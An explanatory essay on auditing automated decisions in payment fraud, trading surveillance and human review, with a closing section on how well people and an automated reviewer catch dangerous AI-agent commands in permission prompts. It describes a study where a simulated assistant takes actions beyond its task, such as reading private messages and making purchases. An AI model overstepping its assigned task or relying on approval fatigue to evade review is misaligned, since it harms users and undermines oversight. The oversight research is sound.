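
When software approves a payment, the company usually learns late whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about the payment company Stripe, Manapat explains that cardholders can take up to two months to notice a fraud and dispute it. In his example, a company that trains a model on 31 December leaves out the last 60 days, so its newest test data come from October. Fraudsters may have changed their methods since then, for example by splitting payments to stay under a limit. But newer data include frauds that customers haven't disputed yet. If 100 frauds of a new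 kind took place in December and customers have disputed only 20 of them, a model trained on those data would learn to treat the other 80 as honest payments.

The bank then has to decide how to use the blocked payments when it trains the next model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that fraud teams commonly record them as frauds. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 honest payments in each round, always of the same kinds, and sets its threshold to block 5% of the payments that its records show as honest. In the first round it blocks 500 honest payments and records them as frauds. The second model learns to treat payments of those kinds as fraud and blocks them again. The bank doesn't count these as mistakes, so it sets the threshold to block 5% of the other 9,500 as well.

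| Round | Honest payments blocked because similar ones were blocked before | Other honest payments blocked | Wrongful blocks according to the records | True share of honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 475 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 975 | 451 | 5% | 14.3% |

By the third round, the bank refuses nearly three times as many honest customers as it thinks it does, and each model appears to confirm the previous one.

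Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained four models in a row and recorded every application a model flagged as a fraud. According to these records, 5% of honest applicants were refused, but the true share among older applicants rose from about 8% to 30%. Separate thresholds for older and younger applicants did not equalize the two groups' rates, because the bank would have set them using the same faulty records. Discarding old training data seemed to make the records more accurate, but it widened the gap between the age groups.

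Leaving the blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem, because the next model is trained on few examples of the frauds that the old one detected best. Manapat describes retraining a model a year later, using the same method and amount of data, and getting much worse results. He attributes most of the decline to the first model's blocking, and only a small part to fraudsters who had adapted.

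Tests of new systems can have the same gap in their data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compares fraud detectors on 16,140 real payments, all of which an earlier system had allowed. The results can't show how the detectors would handle the payments that the earlier system stopped.

### Letting a few suspicious payments through

The remedy is to audit a small random share of both automatic actions. For blocks, Manapat proposes letting some payments through and waiting to see whether anyone disputes them. In his invented example, a company handles a million payments, and its software would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be frauds. Since each payment in the sample represents 20 that scored above 50, the software would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so the software's precision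 is about 80% and its recall about 89%. The company could not have calculated either figure if it had blocked all 100,000 payments.

Such information is expensive. At $500 each, the 4,000 frauds would cost $2 million, while sparing the 1,000 honest customers a refusal would save only $50,000. Manapat suggests giving the team a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud it deliberately lets through, and spending most of it near the threshold, where the software's predictions are least certain. The company might let through 30% of payments with a score of 55 but only one in 10,000 with a score of 100. When Stripe varied the chances in this way, its estimates jumped when a payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of being let through was accepted, because that single payment counted as 10,000.

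An allowance of $10,000 a month covers only 20 frauds of $500 each. If four in five of the payments let through are frauds, the company learns the outcome of 25 payments a month, and its precision could still be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. It also has to sample whole shopping sessions instead of single payments, because fraudsters often try a card ten times in a row, and ten attempts by one person aren't independent evidence.

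Letting some suspicious payments through to learn from them is harder to justify when the money can't be recovered. A cardholder can dispute a fraudulent card payment, but most victims of fraud on Pix never get their money back. Unless the bank promised to compensate them, customers would bear the losses from the experiment. The bank could instead have analysts check a random share of blocked payments, perhaps by calling the customer. This takes staff time, causes some delay, and gives the bank an analyst's opinion about the payment rather than its actual outcome.

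Auditing approvals is cheaper per case. If the company in Manapat's example sent 1% of its 900,000 approved payments to analysts, it would pay $45,000 for 9,000 reviews at $5 each. It could hold those payments until the analysts had finished, which would delay about 8,900 honest customers, or have analysts review them afterward. Either way, the company would learn of new kinds of fraud sooner than it would from disputes, and analysts may notice frauds that no customer would report.

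### When audit evidence is too old to rely on

Even a well-designed audit describes the past, so a bank needs a rule for when its results have become too old. Deng published such a rule in August 2026. A manager first sets limits, for example that at most 2% of automatic approvals may be frauds and at most 5% of automatic blocks may hit honest customers. The software then goes through seven steps in each period, such as a day:

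1. Select payments for audit at random, each with the same known probability.
2. Use only the audits whose true outcomes have arrived by now.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen in advance, and calculate the average age of the evidence.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the error rate, add an allowance for the age of the evidence, and accept the threshold only if the sum stays within the manager's limit.
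5. Choose the accepted thresholds that automate the most approvals and the most blocks. If no threshold for an action passes, switch that automatic action off.
6. If the same payments would qualify for both approval and blocking, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send every other payment to analysts, and count the audits of automatic decisions as part of their workload.

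The allowance in the fourth step is the average age of the evidence multiplied by the fastest rise in the error rate that the manager considers possible. Suppose outcomes take three days to arrive and the window covers 15 days, so the evidence is ten days old on average. If the error rate might rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the allowance is 0.5 points. A threshold with an upper limit of 1.4% then passes, because the total of 1.9% is below 2%. If the rate might rise by 0.07 points a day, the total is 2.1% and the threshold fails. A longer window would lower the upper limit by including more audits, but it would also make the evidence older.

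In one period of Deng's test on online card payments, there were 85 errors in 6,643 audits, and the evidence was 15 days old on average. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% allowed, but this assumed that the rate had not risen since the audits. If the manager had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the chosen threshold would have failed, although a stricter one might have passed. The software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approvals. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent.

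Deng ran the method on three sets of past transactions. The last column shows what happened when the manager let the error rate rise by 2.5% of the limit each period, or 0.05 points a day for the online payments.

| Transactions | Limit on frauds among approvals | Actual frauds among approvals | Decisions automated | Decisions people checked | Decisions automated with an allowance for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
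| Online payments | 2% | 1.38% | 84% | 24% | 5% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 0.01% | 67% | 46% | 5% |
| Bitcoin transfers | 2% | 1.93% | 81% | 43% | 60% |

The shares of automated and checked decisions add up to more than 100% because analysts audited some automated decisions. With an allowance four times as large, the method switched off all automation in the three datasets. The evidence was strong enough for automatic blocking only in the Bitcoin data.

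For the online payments, the workload was lightest when the bank audited 10% of decisions. People then had to check 23% of decisions, compared with 27% when the bank audited 5% and 38% when it audited 30%. The workload was also sometimes far above average. In the European card data, analysts had to check every payment in at least one hour in twenty.

The result therefore depends largely on the manager's guess about how fast errors can rise, and past data gave Deng little help with that guess. When Deng simulated thresholds that had become unsafe, a manager who assumed no change accepted them almost every time in the worst case. A manager who assumed half the true rate of change accepted them up to 61% of the time, and one who assumed the true rate accepted them up to 4% of the time. On a fourth set of data, synthetic applications for bank accounts, 99% of decisions stayed automated even with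 the largest allowance, which Deng had predicted would send everything back to analysts. The evidence was only a month old, and the measured error rate was far below the limit.

The three main tests show the method's drawback more clearly than its benefit. Thresholds that Deng set once and never updated also kept the average share of frauds within the limits, and in two of the three tests they automated more decisions. The tests simulated the audits and delays, and every audit returned the true answer, which is unrealistic for a payment that the bank has blocked. The limits are also based on counts of frauds, regardless of the amounts involved. Among the approved European card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions.

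### Matching alerts to analysts

Analysts differ in skill, so a bank may be able to catch more fraud by choosing who reviews each alert. Suppose one analyst judges 95% of hijacked accounts and 90% of scams correctly, while her colleague judges 90% of hijacked accounts and 60% of scams correctly. Each has time for ten cases, and ten cases of each kind are waiting. If the software assigns the hijacked accounts first and gives each one to the better analyst, she has no time left for the scams and her colleague gets them all. Together they make 15.5 correct decisions on average. If they swap, they make 18. The software therefore has to plan the whole batch at once instead of choosing the best analyst for each case in turn.

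Researchers at the fraud detection company Feedzai and the University of Lisbon tested this idea in two studies in 2023 and 2024, using only simulated analysts. The researchers took synthetic bank account applications with known answers and made each analyst get some of them wrong, with a chance of error that depended on the details of the case.

In the 2023 study, Alves and colleagues created 50 such analysts and 300 combinations of team, workload and absences. Software declined the applications with the highest scores, accepted those with the lowest, and sent the rest to the team. Assigning these cases to analysts at random reduced the total cost of mistakes by about 18% compared with software alone. Predicting each analyst's mistakes and assigning cases accordingly did slightly worse than random assignment when the team contained every type of analyst, probably because the records contained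 too few frauds to learn from. It did better with some teams whose mistakes were easier to predict, such as teams of analysts who relied on only a few details of each application.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) improved the method and tested it with teams of nine analysts. The software needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which is all most companies have. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, giving more weight to costly mistakes, and then assigns a whole batch of cases within everyone's working hours. In six scenarios, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 1% to 19% compared with random assignment. The improvement was clear in five. In the sixth, where wrongly refusing an honest applicant cost very little, it beat random assignment in only 56% of trials.

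Later work has made the simulated analysts more elaborate. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), they make more mistakes as they tire. Two earlier experiments tested whether to show real fraud analysts the software's score. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the score made them faster but less accurate, possibly because the payments were close to the threshold and hard for the software to judge. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), the score saved them almost 30 seconds per decision and made them more accurate. Neither experiment tested which analyst should get which alert.

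Planned assignment could also treat good analysts unfairly. If the software gives the best analyst the hardest cases, her error rate may rise above that of colleagues who get the easy ones, and her employer may hold it against her. Alves, Leitão and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. The employer could then compare analysts on similar work, and the software would keep learning how each of them handles cases it would normally send to someone else.

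## Trading surveillance: alerts for unusual patterns and what they miss

Bank customers often report fraudulent payments that the bank approved, but victims of market abuse seldom notice it. If someone buys shares on a tip about a takeover, the sellers see an ordinary sale at the market price. Brokers and exchanges therefore depend on software that raises alerts about suspicious trading, and they have few confirmed cases to test it against.

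### Automatic limits before the order, people afterward

US regulators monitor trading in shares and options with a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It collects every order, change, cancellation and execution, according to *Consolidated Audit Trail*, a page from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers. In the first quarter of 2026, the database received an average of 788 billion records a day, with a peak of 1.1 trillion. In 2016, regulators had planned for about 58 billion, according to the *Comment Letter on Concept Release* (2026) from CAT LLC, the company responsible for the database.

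Orders arrive too fast for people to approve, so software checks them before they leave a broker. It rejects any order that is too large, too far from the market price or over the client's credit limit. These limits stop typing errors and runaway programs, but they don't show why somebody traded. An insider who buys 5,000 shares passes all of them, and the evidence against the purchase may appear only when the company publishes its news a week later. People therefore look for abuse after the trade.

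In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm lacked adequate limits and lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which penalized Knight in 2013, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened that morning. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

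### Duties to monitor and report

Article 16(2) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in amended form after Brexit, requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to have effective systems "to detect and report suspicious orders and transactions". They must notify the regulator without delay once they have a reasonable suspicion. The EU's detailed rules also require an appropriate level of human analysis, so a firm can't leave the whole task to software.

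In the United States, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to review trades in their own and their employees' accounts for insider trading and manipulation, and to investigate suspicious trades promptly. FINRA also uses the rule against brokers who fail to supervise their customers' trading.

These laws largely let each firm choose its own alerts, thresholds and staffing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks only that the arrangements suit the scale, size and nature of the business. Because each firm designs its own rule for selecting trades to review, a regulator may not discover that the rule doesn't work until a suspicious trade goes unreported.

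### A rule that works backward from the news

A typical rule for insider dealing combines a trade, a price move and a news item:

1. A news feed delivers an announcement about a company.
2. The software checks whether the share price moved by more than a set amount, such as 8%.
3. It searches a set number of days before the news, called the look-back period, for clients who bought before a rise or sold before a fall.
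4. It raises an alert if the trade or the profit was large enough to matter.

Suppose a client buys £100,000 of shares eight days before a takeover announcement lifts the price by 25%. Software that checks the ten days before the announcement can flag the purchase, but a five-day check would miss it. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022) describes a few firms that looked back only 24 hours, although people may know about a deal long before its announcement. Looking back further also flags more people who bought for ordinary reasons.

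The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) to the London broker Dinosaur Merchant Bank describes what an alert rule can miss when it checks only a few days of trading. Around the end of January 2025, a client spent about five days building up a large position in contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on a share's price. The client sold shortly after an announcement about a potential sale and made £3.36 million. The broker's rule checked the previous seven days (five working days) and raised no insider dealing alert, but the FCA concluded that a longer period would have produced one.

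### Comparing traders with their peers and their past

In trading, an anomaly detector usually compares a purchase with the same trader's past purchases and with those of similar traders. Suppose a detector measures how many standard deviations a purchase lies above each average, and raises an alert when either figure exceeds 4:

| | Purchase | Own average (standard deviation) | Distance from own past | Peer average (standard deviation) | Distance from peers |
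|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | £60,000 | £20,000 (£5,000) | 8 | £50,000 (£20,000) | 0.5 |
| Client 2 | £150,000 | £145,000 (£10,000) | 0.5 | £50,000 (£20,000) | 5 |

Both clients trigger an alert, but a detector that compared clients only with their peers, or only with their own past, would have missed one of them. Comparing with peers also helps on days when an interest rate decision makes everyone trade more than usual, because thousands of clients would look suspicious if compared only with their own past.

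Some abuse stands out clearly this way. FINRA (2025) describes fraudsters who take over a customer's account, sell the customer's investments and buy stock in a small company whose share price they are inflating. Few account holders have ever done anything similar. The same schemes use accounts held in different names but under common control. If each account buys a modest amount, none looks unusual, and if the detector treats the accounts as one another's peers, their shared behavior becomes the norm. The detector can also miss a client who has manipulated prices since opening an account, because the client's new trades resemble the old ones.

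Unusual behavior is often innocent. Two clients of the broker Dinosaur bought shares in a company about a week before a press report of a takeover, and neither had traded that share through Dinosaur before. A detector could flag every client's first purchase of a share, but honest investors often buy shares they haven't traded before.

### Why spoofing shows only across a sequence of orders

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose buyers are offering $20.00 for a share and sellers are asking $20.02. A spoofer who wants to buy 1,000 shares cheaply takes four steps:

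1. She places a real order to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00.
2. She places orders to sell 50,000 shares at slightly higher prices than anyone is paying.
3. Other traders, many of them using software, conclude that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells her 1,000 shares at $20.00.
4. She cancels the 50,000-share orders within a second.

She has saved $20 compared with paying $20.02, and doing this 500 times a day would save $10,000. The practice can carry severe penalties. In June, Appel (2026) reported on one such case in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*.

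Honest traders also place large orders and cancel them when prices change, so no single step proves manipulation. The evidence is the combination of a large order on one side, a small purchase on the other, a quick cancellation and many repetitions. To find this pattern, software has to link all of a trader's orders chronologically, including those that never led to a trade. The FCA found firms that didn't monitor all cancelled and amended orders. In the example, their records would show only a purchase of 1,000 shares at the market price. For the same reason, a random audit has to draw whole trading sessions, as it does with card payments.

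If the spoofer sends the real order through one broker and the false ones through another, neither broker has the full sequence. The US audit trail gives each customer an identifier that regulators can follow across brokers. In 2026 the SEC decided to keep the identifier, although CAT LLC estimates that dropping it would have cut hosting costs by at least $6.5 million. Regulators still have to wait for the linked records. Changes the SEC approved in March 2026 moved the deadline for providing them from five days after the trade to six.

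FINRA, which looks for such patterns across the whole US market, has replaced most of its hand-written manipulation rules with neural networks. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the networks learn from labeled examples of trading activity. For some kinds of manipulation there were too few examples, so staff had to search for more or construct them. In 2022, people still reviewed everything the networks flagged.

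### Ninety true alerts and 9,999 false ones

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 trades are abusive. An alert system with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate trades. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are correct, a precision of 0.9%. At ten minutes per alert, analysts would need about 1,700 hours to review them all.

Better recall hardly changes this. If the system caught all 100 abusive trades, precision would rise to about 1%. Reducing false positives changes it a great deal:

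| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Velocity Clearing, a US broker, raised far more alerts than it could review. From December 2019 to June 2023 its system produced nearly 150,000. LeapRate's *FINRA Fines Velocity Clearing $1m Over Supervisory Failures* describes a compliance department that at times had one employee and often closed hundreds or even thousands of alerts in a day. In July 2023 the firm installed a more sensitive system, which made the backlog worse. The new system produced about 15.2 million alerts, roughly 100 times as many in a shorter period. FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance with rules* reports that the firm closed nearly all of them without investigation, and that 5.2 million were still waiting in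 early 2025. In the settlement, which Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* dates to 30 September 2025, FINRA also faulted the firm's supervision before the upgrade.

### Three ways to reduce the pile

Firms can group related alerts into one case. If a client's 300 suspicious orders in one share produce 300 alerts, an analyst can judge them together in a few minutes and see the pattern more clearly. But a mistake about a group affects everything in it. FindKnowDo's *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading* describes firms that failed to review about 1,000 options alerts covering about 125,000 trades.

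Grouping by client also separates the accounts of people who act together. In its December 2025 findings, FINRA criticized reviews that failed to look for patterns over several days, across customers or across types of alert. Suppose one client sells a share to another at an agreed price every afternoon for a week. Ten files, one per client per day, might each contain one small trade that seems harmless.

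Firms can also set different alert thresholds for different types of security. A 3% daily move may be routine for a small company's shares but extraordinary for a government bond. A single threshold of 3% would fill the queue with alerts about small companies' shares and miss most suspicious bond trades. The FCA found firms with this problem. FINRA reported thresholds that were too low or too high to identify meaningful activity, or that didn't suit the type of security. FINRA also found firms that failed to re-examine their thresholds as their business, their customers or the market changed.

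Tailoring thresholds to each group of securities creates more settings to get wrong. A firm that sets a threshold for each of 12 alert types in each of 15 groups has 180 thresholds to maintain. If one is so high that nothing ever exceeds it, the lack of alerts looks the same as a lack of abuse. Traders who work out a threshold can also stay just below it.

A firm can also use a second model to score the alerts and have analysts open only the highest-scoring ones. If the model keeps 80 of the 90 true alerts and 500 of the 9,999 false ones, precision rises from 0.9% to 14%, while overall recall falls from 90% to 80%. The second model can't recover the ten abusive trades that never produced an alert.

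A model trained on past alerts, like a fraud model, learns from any wrong labels in its training data. If Velocity had trained a model on its closed alerts, the model would have learned that almost every alert was harmless. The monthly quality check at Dinosaur, a broker, covered only the alerts that its system had labeled high risk and those that staff had already investigated further. No document explained what the system counted as high risk. If the system wrongly rated an alert as low risk and an analyst closed it without further investigation, the quality check would never include it.

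### Alerts that kept coming while trades went unmonitored

All these methods depend on the system receiving the trades and applying the intended rule to them. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three unnamed firms where that didn't happen.

Firm A bought a surveillance system whose insider dealing rule needed both a large price move and a news item to raise an alert. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the rule raised no alerts for more than three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked why it had not reported some suspicious trading.

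At Firm B, a rule for corporate bonds was supposed to flag trades that came shortly before a large price move. Because of a coding mistake, it worked only if the firm also traded the bond on the day of the move. If a client bought a bond on Monday, its price jumped on Wednesday and the firm didn't trade it that day, the rule produced no alert. This made little difference for popular bonds, which the firm traded constantly, but the rule could miss suspicious trades in rarely traded ones. The fault lasted for years, partly because the rule produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA. The firm took those alerts as evidence that the rule worked, inferring good recall from good precision.

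Firm C let some clients connect directly to a trading venue. For several years, their orders didn't reach its surveillance system, although the firm believed they arrived daily. Orders that its own staff handled did reach the system and produced alerts, which may have reassured the firm that nothing was missing.

A steady supply of plausible alerts is therefore poor evidence that surveillance covers the whole business. At Firms B and C, the alerts came from the parts of the business where surveillance worked, so their quality showed nothing about the rest.

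Dinosaur had versions of several of these faults. In June 2024 it introduced a new order system that let clients trade directly on exchanges. Nobody was responsible for checking that those trades reached surveillance, and for four months they didn't, leaving out 2,194 trades worth $3.05 billion. Weekly trades rose by about 45% after the launch, while alerts fell by 42% compared with the previous four months, so alerts per trade fell by about 60%. The board received a monthly count of alerts, but without the earlier months' figures or a breakdown by type. Dinosaur discovered the gap in September, after the FCA asked about trades the broker hadn't reported.

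Dinosaur's news feed was also faulty, but unlike Firm A, Dinosaur knew about the fault. Its board first heard in December 2023 that the system was failing to pick up news, and the problem appeared in every monthly compliance report for six months. The broker pressed its supplier and eventually chose a new one, but the replacement didn't go live until April 2025. Until then, insider dealing checks depended largely on trading staff.

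Large firms with big compliance budgets have had similar gaps. Katz reports in *J.P. Morgan Agrees to Pay $200M to Settle CFTC Charges* that JPMorgan was adding a new exchange in June 2021 when it found that its surveillance of several venues wasn't working properly. A worldwide review found gaps on at least 30 venues, some dating back to 2014 or earlier. In its order, the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, attributed some of the gaps to configuration problems that kept exchange data out of the surveillance system. On one venue, the bank had failed to capture billions of trading orders.

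In March 2024 the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, fined JP Morgan $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it $98.2 million. The CFTC (2024) followed in May with a $200 million penalty, but $100 million paid under another settlement counted toward it (FinanceFeeds, *CFTC fines JP Morgan $200 million for not monitoring billions of orders*, 2024), so the total was about $448 million.

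The same faults occur in other forms of supervision. FINRA found that IFP Securities relied on software to identify questionable recommendations of investment funds, and that the software raised no alerts from November 2022 to November 2025. A firm may also have no procedure for an entire type of abuse. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures* describes a trading venue whose written procedures didn't cover spoofing. In November 2025, the venue began installing software to detect spoofing.

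### Testing whether the alerts cover the trading

Firms need to test the data and logic behind their alerts as well as the thresholds. In 2023, the FCA asked nine investment banks how they tested their alerts for front running, which means trading ahead of a client's order. About half said they concentrated on calibrating thresholds. Changing thresholds would not have fixed Firm A's inactive news feed, Firm B's faulty code or Firm C's missing orders. Dinosaur reviewed its calibration at least once a year, but those reviews didn't find its faults.

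The firm reconciles its records by comparing the number of orders, cancellations and trades that each venue recorded with the number that its surveillance system received. It has to do this separately for each venue, product and type of connection. Suppose a firm sends 10 million orders a day, of which 50,000 go to one small exchange. If those 50,000 never reach the surveillance system, the total is only 0.5% too low, and a check that tolerates a 1% difference will miss the gap. The list of venues should come from a source outside the surveillance system, such as the exchanges' invoices, because a venue that nobody connected won't be on the system's own list. The firm can also count news items. If the feed delivered none yesterday, it is probably broken.

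The firm can also count alerts by type. Some of Dinosaur's alert types never fired during the eleven months that the FCA examined, and nobody checked whether they were switched on. A period without alerts is stronger evidence of a fault when the type normally fires often. If a working alert fires on average 20 times a month, one month without any is almost conclusive. If it fires on average once every two months, there is about a 5% chance of six months without any even when nothing is wrong.

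Seeded test cases could have exposed Firm B's mistake, which reconciliation would have missed because the firm had all the data it needed. A tester could have created a fictitious bond purchase followed by a price jump, once with a trade by the firm on the day of the jump and once without. The second case would have produced no alert. Such tests matter even more for neural networks. Engineers can compare the code of a hand-written rule with the rule itself, but a network has no written rules to check, as C.K. Chow, who led the technical work at FINRA, pointed out.

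The tester should enter the fictitious orders in a test copy of the trading system, where they follow the same route as real ones. At Firm C, orders placed straight into the surveillance database would have produced alerts while real orders were still going missing. The test should continue until a named person receives the alert, because a warning sent to an unread mailbox is useless, as Knight's emails were. The firm should repeat the test whenever a connected system changes, because new software caused the gap at Dinosaur.

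A system that produces alerts for all 30 seeded cases in such a test could still miss up to about 10% of similar cases, according to the rule of three. It may also miss nearly all cases of a kind that the tester didn't imagine.

When an incident in its own business comes to light by another route, a firm can check whether its surveillance system had raised an alert. A trader might report a suspicious colleague or client, a regulator might ask questions, or prosecutors might announce charges. Firm B discovered its fault this way, after someone on the trading side reported a concern and the compliance team found no matching alert. Dinosaur had no procedure for this check, and the FCA thinks the firm would probably have found its gap sooner with one.

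If the system had flagged 12 of 20 such incidents, its recall for them would be 60%. Its recall for abuse in general may be different, because people are more likely to notice a very large profit before a takeover than 500 small gains from spoofing. Still, these are real cases that nobody chose with the alert rules in mind, so they usefully complement the cases a tester invents.

In the example with a million trades, 989,911 produced no alert, and ten of those were abusive. A random sample of 1,000 trades without alerts would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The firm can improve its chances by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If the rule requires a price move of 8%, analysts could review some trades that came before moves of 6% to 8%. The threshold is too high if they find several that deserve a report, and may be about right if they find none. Even then,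 the firm would still miss abuse that involves no price move.

When a test reveals a gap, the firm can run the old trades through the repaired system. Dinosaur did this in July 2025 for the four months of missing data. The 2,194 trades produced 2,916 alerts for analysts to review, 2,723 of them for possible insider dealing, and the review led to several late reports to the FCA. Rerunning the trades was possible only because the records still existed. Data in the US audit trail may now be deleted after three years, and some of JPMorgan's gaps lasted longer than that.

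## What reviewers catch, and what lowers their accuracy

Reviewers stop a wrong decision only if they recognize it as wrong. Overall recall is therefore the selection rule's recall multiplied by the reviewers' recall. In the running example, the risk score sends 400 of the day's 1,000 errors to review. If reviewers recognize 60% of the errors they see, they catch 240, and overall recall is 24% instead of 40%. If they recognize only 13.6%, as people did in a large trial in 2026, they catch 54 and approve the other 346.

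When a reviewer approves a mistaken decision, the error can become harder to find later. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a program in which software flags possible mistakes in US food aid payments. Cases the software misses can still come up in ordinary reviews, but cases it flags are not reviewed again if the reviewer fails to correct them. In the simulation, a low rate of human correction therefore did slightly more damage than a low rate of flagging.

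### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The 2026 trial compared people with the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the request.

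The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the automated reviewer and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also hard for people to notice.

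Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is called approval fatigue, but tiredness may not explain all of it, because testers who got through 50 requests may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. Most of the misses had another cause, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

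In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently, not that they spotted a danger. The trial is better evidence because every session contained a command that the tester should have refused.

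However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer who could lose a week's work may read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The commands were "clearly dangerous", so they may have been easier for software to recognize than the mistakes agents usually make. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that constant approvals don't keep people safe. But he noted that 11% of the commands still got past the automated reviewer, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

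Anthropic's figures from real use can't show whether auto mode leads to less serious harm than manual approval. The rate of serious harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval, but only among sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. If those systems flagged 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions and 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, the same rates would mean about seven harmful sessions in auto mode and six with manual approval.

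People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The study described each action in plain language, and some participants may have refused actions they disliked without noticing that these went beyond the task. Unwanted actions were also far more common, at more than a third of the total.

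### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything become more willing to answer that nothing is there, and they may give that answer too quickly. Training doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

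*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew in advance what percentage were cancerous. They missed a smaller share when half the cells were cancerous.

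A common remedy is to ask several people and follow the majority, but this makes things worse when each person misses more than half of the errors. Suppose each of three reviewers recognizes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others. At least two of them recognize it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, their majority vote misses only 22%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses 65%. In the blood-cell experiment, the majority's miss rate at 10% prevalence rose as the group grew from one person to seven, because the students all tended to answer "normal" and their mistakes didn't cancel out.

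An operator could instead act if any of the three reviewers objects. Three independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would together miss 13%. But if each wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions, at least one will object to about 14% of correct decisions.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. Users got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the feedback images for some users and a balanced 50% for others. The balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms on the other images, so the two kinds of mistake became much more equal.

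Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. With 20% feedback, groups of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and averages of nine probabilities missed considerably fewer. Epping and colleagues then used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities. This correction alone raised the misses to about 55%, because the averages were now systematically too low. Among cells with an average of 29% to 43%, about three in four were cancerous. When the researchers also corrected the group averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. An operator that keeps some cases with known answers can correct its reviewers' judgments in the same way.

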